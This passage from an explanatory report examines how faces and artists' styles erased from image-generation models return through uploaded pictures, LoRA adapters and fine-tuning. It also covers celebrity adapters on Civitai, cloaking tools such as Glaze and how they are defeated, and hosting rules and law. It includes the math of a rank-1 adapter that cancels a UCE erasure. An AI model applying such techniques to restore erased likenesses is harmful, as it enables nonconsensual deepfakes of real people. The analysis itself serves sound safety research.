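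That reason is a little surprising, since Sun and colleagues found that MACE and SPEED could erase 100 celebrities and leave more than 90% of pictures of other celebrities recognisable. General damage might obscure the trace of an erased name and so protect the person. But the calculation depends on the encoding of the name and treats an actor's name the same way as a painter's, so a developer shouldn't assume that celebrities' faces are protected.

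A developer can avoid the problem by making the edit before it first publishes the model and keeping the original weights private. Later requests are harder to hide, because anyone can compare each new version with the last. A hosted service doesn't publish its weights, but its refusals can also reveal names. If it draws most politicians but refuses to draw one, users may guess that this politician opted out.

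## How styles and faces return through uploads and add-on training

Even a perfect erasure removes only what a model learned from its training pictures, and users can supply new pictures. They can upload a photograph or drawing to a hosted editor, or train an adapter for an open-weight model on a small set of pictures. They can do either without using the name that the developer blocked, excluded or erased.

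Uploads and add-on training both work because a model trained on a great many portraits learns how faces vary, and can draw combinations of features that weren't in its training data. A name selects one such combination, but so can a photograph or a few extra weights. *Adapters as Data* (2026) uses 64,974 adapters for a single model, which together reproduce 9,256 synthetic faces. They all respond to the same placeholder word, so the information about which face to draw must come from the adapter. Styles work in much the same way, since the photographs-only model in *Opt-In Art* learned painters' styles from as few as nine paintings.

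### Uploaded pictures

In an editor, the uploaded picture supplies the likeness and the model only has to preserve it. An editor that preserves more detail is more useful for family photographs, but also better at faking them. According to OpenAI, Images 2.5 keeps more of a picture's details when users change its setting, style or composition, but its greater realism could also allow more convincing deepfakes.

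A list of forbidden names doesn't help when a user uploads a photo, because the user can type "this man" instead of a name. The service has to work out who is in the photo, what the edit would do to them and whether they agreed to it.

Detecting that an upload shows a person is much easier than identifying the person. The classifier OpenAI used on uploads in 2025 caught 99% of the realistic pictures of people in its test set, but it couldn't tell who they were. To apply a public figure's opt-out to uploads, a service would have to compare uploaded faces with reference photos of everyone who had opted out. That might work for a few thousand public figures, but it would also mean running face recognition on private people's pictures, and it wouldn't protect a private person who had never contacted the service.

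The edit itself is easier to judge, and OpenAI checks the picture and prompt together for malicious edits. A request to undress the person in a photograph breaks the rules whoever that person is, so the service can refuse it without identifying anyone. Adding the same person to the crowd at a political rally is harder to judge, because whether the picture deceives depends on where they really were.

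Consent is the hardest to check, because a woman editing her own portrait and a former partner editing the same portrait can send identical requests. In its safety document for Images 2.5, OpenAI doesn't explain how it establishes consent. A service can have users declare that they have consent, as Sora did, or have the person in the picture confirm it. Confirmation takes more effort but is much better evidence.

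Uploaded drawings raise the same problem for styles. A user can upload an illustration and ask for a new scene drawn the same way without naming the artist. To block the request, the service would have to recognise the style, which software does poorly, and even then the user might be the illustrator.

### How an adapter gets around an edit

In the simplest adapter, of rank 1, the two thin matrices are a single column, $b$, and a single row, $a^{T}$. When the adapter is attached to one of the model's matrices, $W$, the output for an input $z$ becomes

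$$Wz+b\,(a^{T}z)$$

The numbers in $a$ determine which inputs the adapter responds to, and those in $b$ determine what it adds to the output. The adapter adds nothing for an input at right angles to $a$, so it can change the result for one name and leave some others unchanged.

In the two-number example for UCE, the edit replaced the identity matrix with one that sends the erased name, $(1,0)$, to $(0,1)$. A rank-1 adapter can reverse this exactly:

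$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The same holds for real models. UCE changes a matrix in at most one independent direction per erased name, so an adapter whose rank equals the number of names is always large enough to cancel the change. Training probably won't find that exact adapter, but it doesn't need to, because it can also bring the style back through layers that UCE didn't change.

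### Relearning after erasure

*Erased or Dormant?* fine-tuned models after ESD or UCE had erased ten kinds of object from them. Training on pictures of each object raised average recognition from 0.48% to 46.98% after ESD and from 11.24% to 58.25% after UCE, compared with 74.88% for the original model. But the pictures can themselves teach the object, and the paper didn't compare relearning with first-time learning. After UCE and fine-tuning, a classifier recognised chain saws in 98.5% of images, against 77.25% for the original model, so the training must have added to what the original model had learned.

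By the study's CLIP scores, fine-tuning also restored the styles of Picasso, Van Gogh, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio. Some of these scores are hard to believe. Caravaggio's reached 0.971, but a picture that matches its text well usually scores around 0.3.

Another test trained the edited model to follow an amplified version of the name's effect, which raised recognition after ESD to 76.68%. The original model probably supplied that effect, since the paper's formula uses the symbol for the original weights. ESD also reverses what the name does, so amplifying the edited model's own response would push pictures further from the object. If so, the training copied the object back in, and the result is not good evidence that the concept was dormant in the edited model.

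Restoring one object, a cassette player, took four to six minutes on a single consumer graphics card. Even the original model drew a recognisable cassette player in only 6.75% of images.

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found better evidence in *Unstable Unlearning* that faces survive erasure. They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. EraseDiff, in the table, is another method that erases by fine-tuning.

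| Method | Erased celebrities recognised before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on other celebrities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |

None of the training pictures showed an erased celebrity, so the model can't have learned those faces from them. Most of the faces must still have been in the model after ESD and EraseDiff. Someone who only wants better portraits could therefore bring back the erased people by accident.

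UCE's edit survived fine-tuning, even though inputs found by search easily bring back what UCE erases. Ordinary fine-tuning apparently doesn't reconnect the name to the face. The strength of the edit may also matter, because UCE erased 100 names much less thoroughly in Sun and colleagues' test.

Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a simplified model and concluded that a concept returns to the extent that fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that the erasure had suppressed. This fits a result in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026). After ESD-u, which edits the layers outside cross-attention, golf balls returned with only 50 fine-tuning images and Van Gogh's style returned with more images. After ESD-x, which edits only cross-attention, his style didn't return. The paper attributes this difference to standard fine-tuning updating the same weights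 as ESD-u. However, ESD-u held up better than ESD-x against inputs found by search.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares relearning with first-time learning, though it measures classification accuracy, not generated images. Given five examples of the forgotten data, models treated with two of the unlearning methods reached 90% accuracy sooner than models retrained without that data, which were learning it for the first time. A model treated with another method didn't recover at all during the test. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on an erased face or style yet.

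For a person who wants to be left out, it may not matter much whether the model has truly lost the ability to produce their face, because someone can train an adapter to restore it.

### How many adapters imitate real people

Most of the evidence comes from Civitai, a site for sharing image models and adapters. It already had tens of thousands of customised models in August 2023, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models there with the tag "Celebrity" by the end of 2024, 80% of them LoRA adapters. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found the site's own flag for real people on 33,804 of 221,304 adapters, or about 15%.

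Hawkins and colleagues checked 2,083 such models on Civitai and Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models, and found that 96% depicted women. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Many makers reported using as few as 20 pictures, and a great many private people have that many online.

A fairly small group made most of these models. Only 2,804 users had uploaded a "Celebrity" model to Civitai, and one of them had uploaded 975, so banning a few accounts could have a noticeable effect.

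Civitai also let users pay others to make things for them. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025 and confirmed that 323 (6.7%) were for likenesses of real people. This is probably an undercount because, for requests with explicit pictures, the language model that searched for real people received only the titles and descriptions.

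No one appears to have published a similar count for living artists, although adapters that imitate them clearly exist. After Greg Rutkowski and other artists asked Stability AI in 2022 to remove their work, someone built an image generator specifically for Rutkowski's style, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System After He Begs to Be Removed*. In January 2025, the second most downloaded adapter on Civitai, with 520,245 downloads, was titled "Not Artists Styles for Pony Diffusion". It isn't clear from the title whose styles, if anyone's, the adapter imitates.

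### Altering pictures before posting them

Artists can try to make their pictures bad training material. Glaze, a free tool that Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago introduced in 2023, makes small changes to a picture so that a model's image encoder mistakes its style. The tool first makes a copy of the artwork in a very different style, then looks for a change, $\delta$, that brings the original close to that copy:

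$$\min_{\delta}\;\lVert\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x_T)\rVert_2^2\quad\text{with the visible change kept below a limit}$$

Here $x$ is the artwork, $x_T$ is the copy in the other style and $\Phi$ is the encoder. People still see the artist's style, but an adapter trained on the altered pictures learns something closer to the other style. Shan and colleagues reported that Glaze disrupted more than 92% of imitations under normal conditions and more than 85% when the imitator tried to counter it.

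Later tests were much less encouraging. Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). After fairly simple processing of the protected pictures, models trained on them again produced imitations that human judges found convincing. In 2025 Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, which detects and removes this kind of protection. It recognised pictures altered by Nightshade, a related tool from the Glaze team, with 99.98% accuracy.

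Timing also favours the imitator, because an artist has to choose a protection when posting a picture, and an imitator can save the picture until there is a way around it. A better version of the cloaking tool doesn't protect copies that people have already downloaded. Cloaking may still hinder someone who trains on whatever they find without checking it. It is even less useful to actors, because other people take and publish most of their photographs.

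### Hosting rules, takedown and liability

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't stop anyone from training an adapter, but a hosting site can refuse to distribute it. Until May 2025, Civitai allowed adapters of real people as long as the pictures advertising them weren't suggestive, and removed a likeness if the person asked. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated May 22, banned all depictions of real people. The ban included fan art of characters played by a recognisable actor, such as Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones, but not artists' styles.

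Civitai cited new laws on deepfakes and the demands of the payment companies it was negotiating with. It said likenesses might return once it could verify consent. Another site, Tensor.Art, then "temporarily" restricted celebrity models, also under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

After the ban, Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. It isn't clear whether that breaks Hugging Face's rules. Hawkins and colleagues quote a rule against content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, while 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbids such models. If 5,000 is close to the full number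 of re-uploads, the ban removed about nine in ten of these models from the two sites, but not from the computers of people who already had them.

The new pages on Hugging Face don't reveal whom the adapters depict, and hosts mostly rely on uploaders' own descriptions. A host can recognise an exact copy of a deleted file by its digital fingerprint, but not a newly trained adapter of the same person. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proposes examining the adapter's weights instead. Its program first searches, without generating any pictures, for prompts to which the adapter responds strongly. It then generates pictures from the best few prompts, with and without the adapter, and looks for a consistent difference. A moderator would then see the face, but would still have to find out whose it was and whether that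 person had agreed.

Takedown rules mainly cover pictures. For example, Recraft promises in its *Take It Down Policy* to remove intimate images from its image service within 48 hours of a valid request. People can use an adapter to make such images, but the adapter isn't an image, so whether a host deletes it on request depends on the host's own rules.

The remaining control is the user's own liability. The American Take It Down Act punishes publishing intimate fakes but not making them. Britain also banned only distribution at first, then made creating them an offence in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Someone who trains an adapter on an illustrator's pictures copies them and may infringe copyright, even though the style isn't protected. These laws can be enforced only if somebody discovers the violation, and when people train and run a model on their own computers, that usually happens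 only if they share the results.
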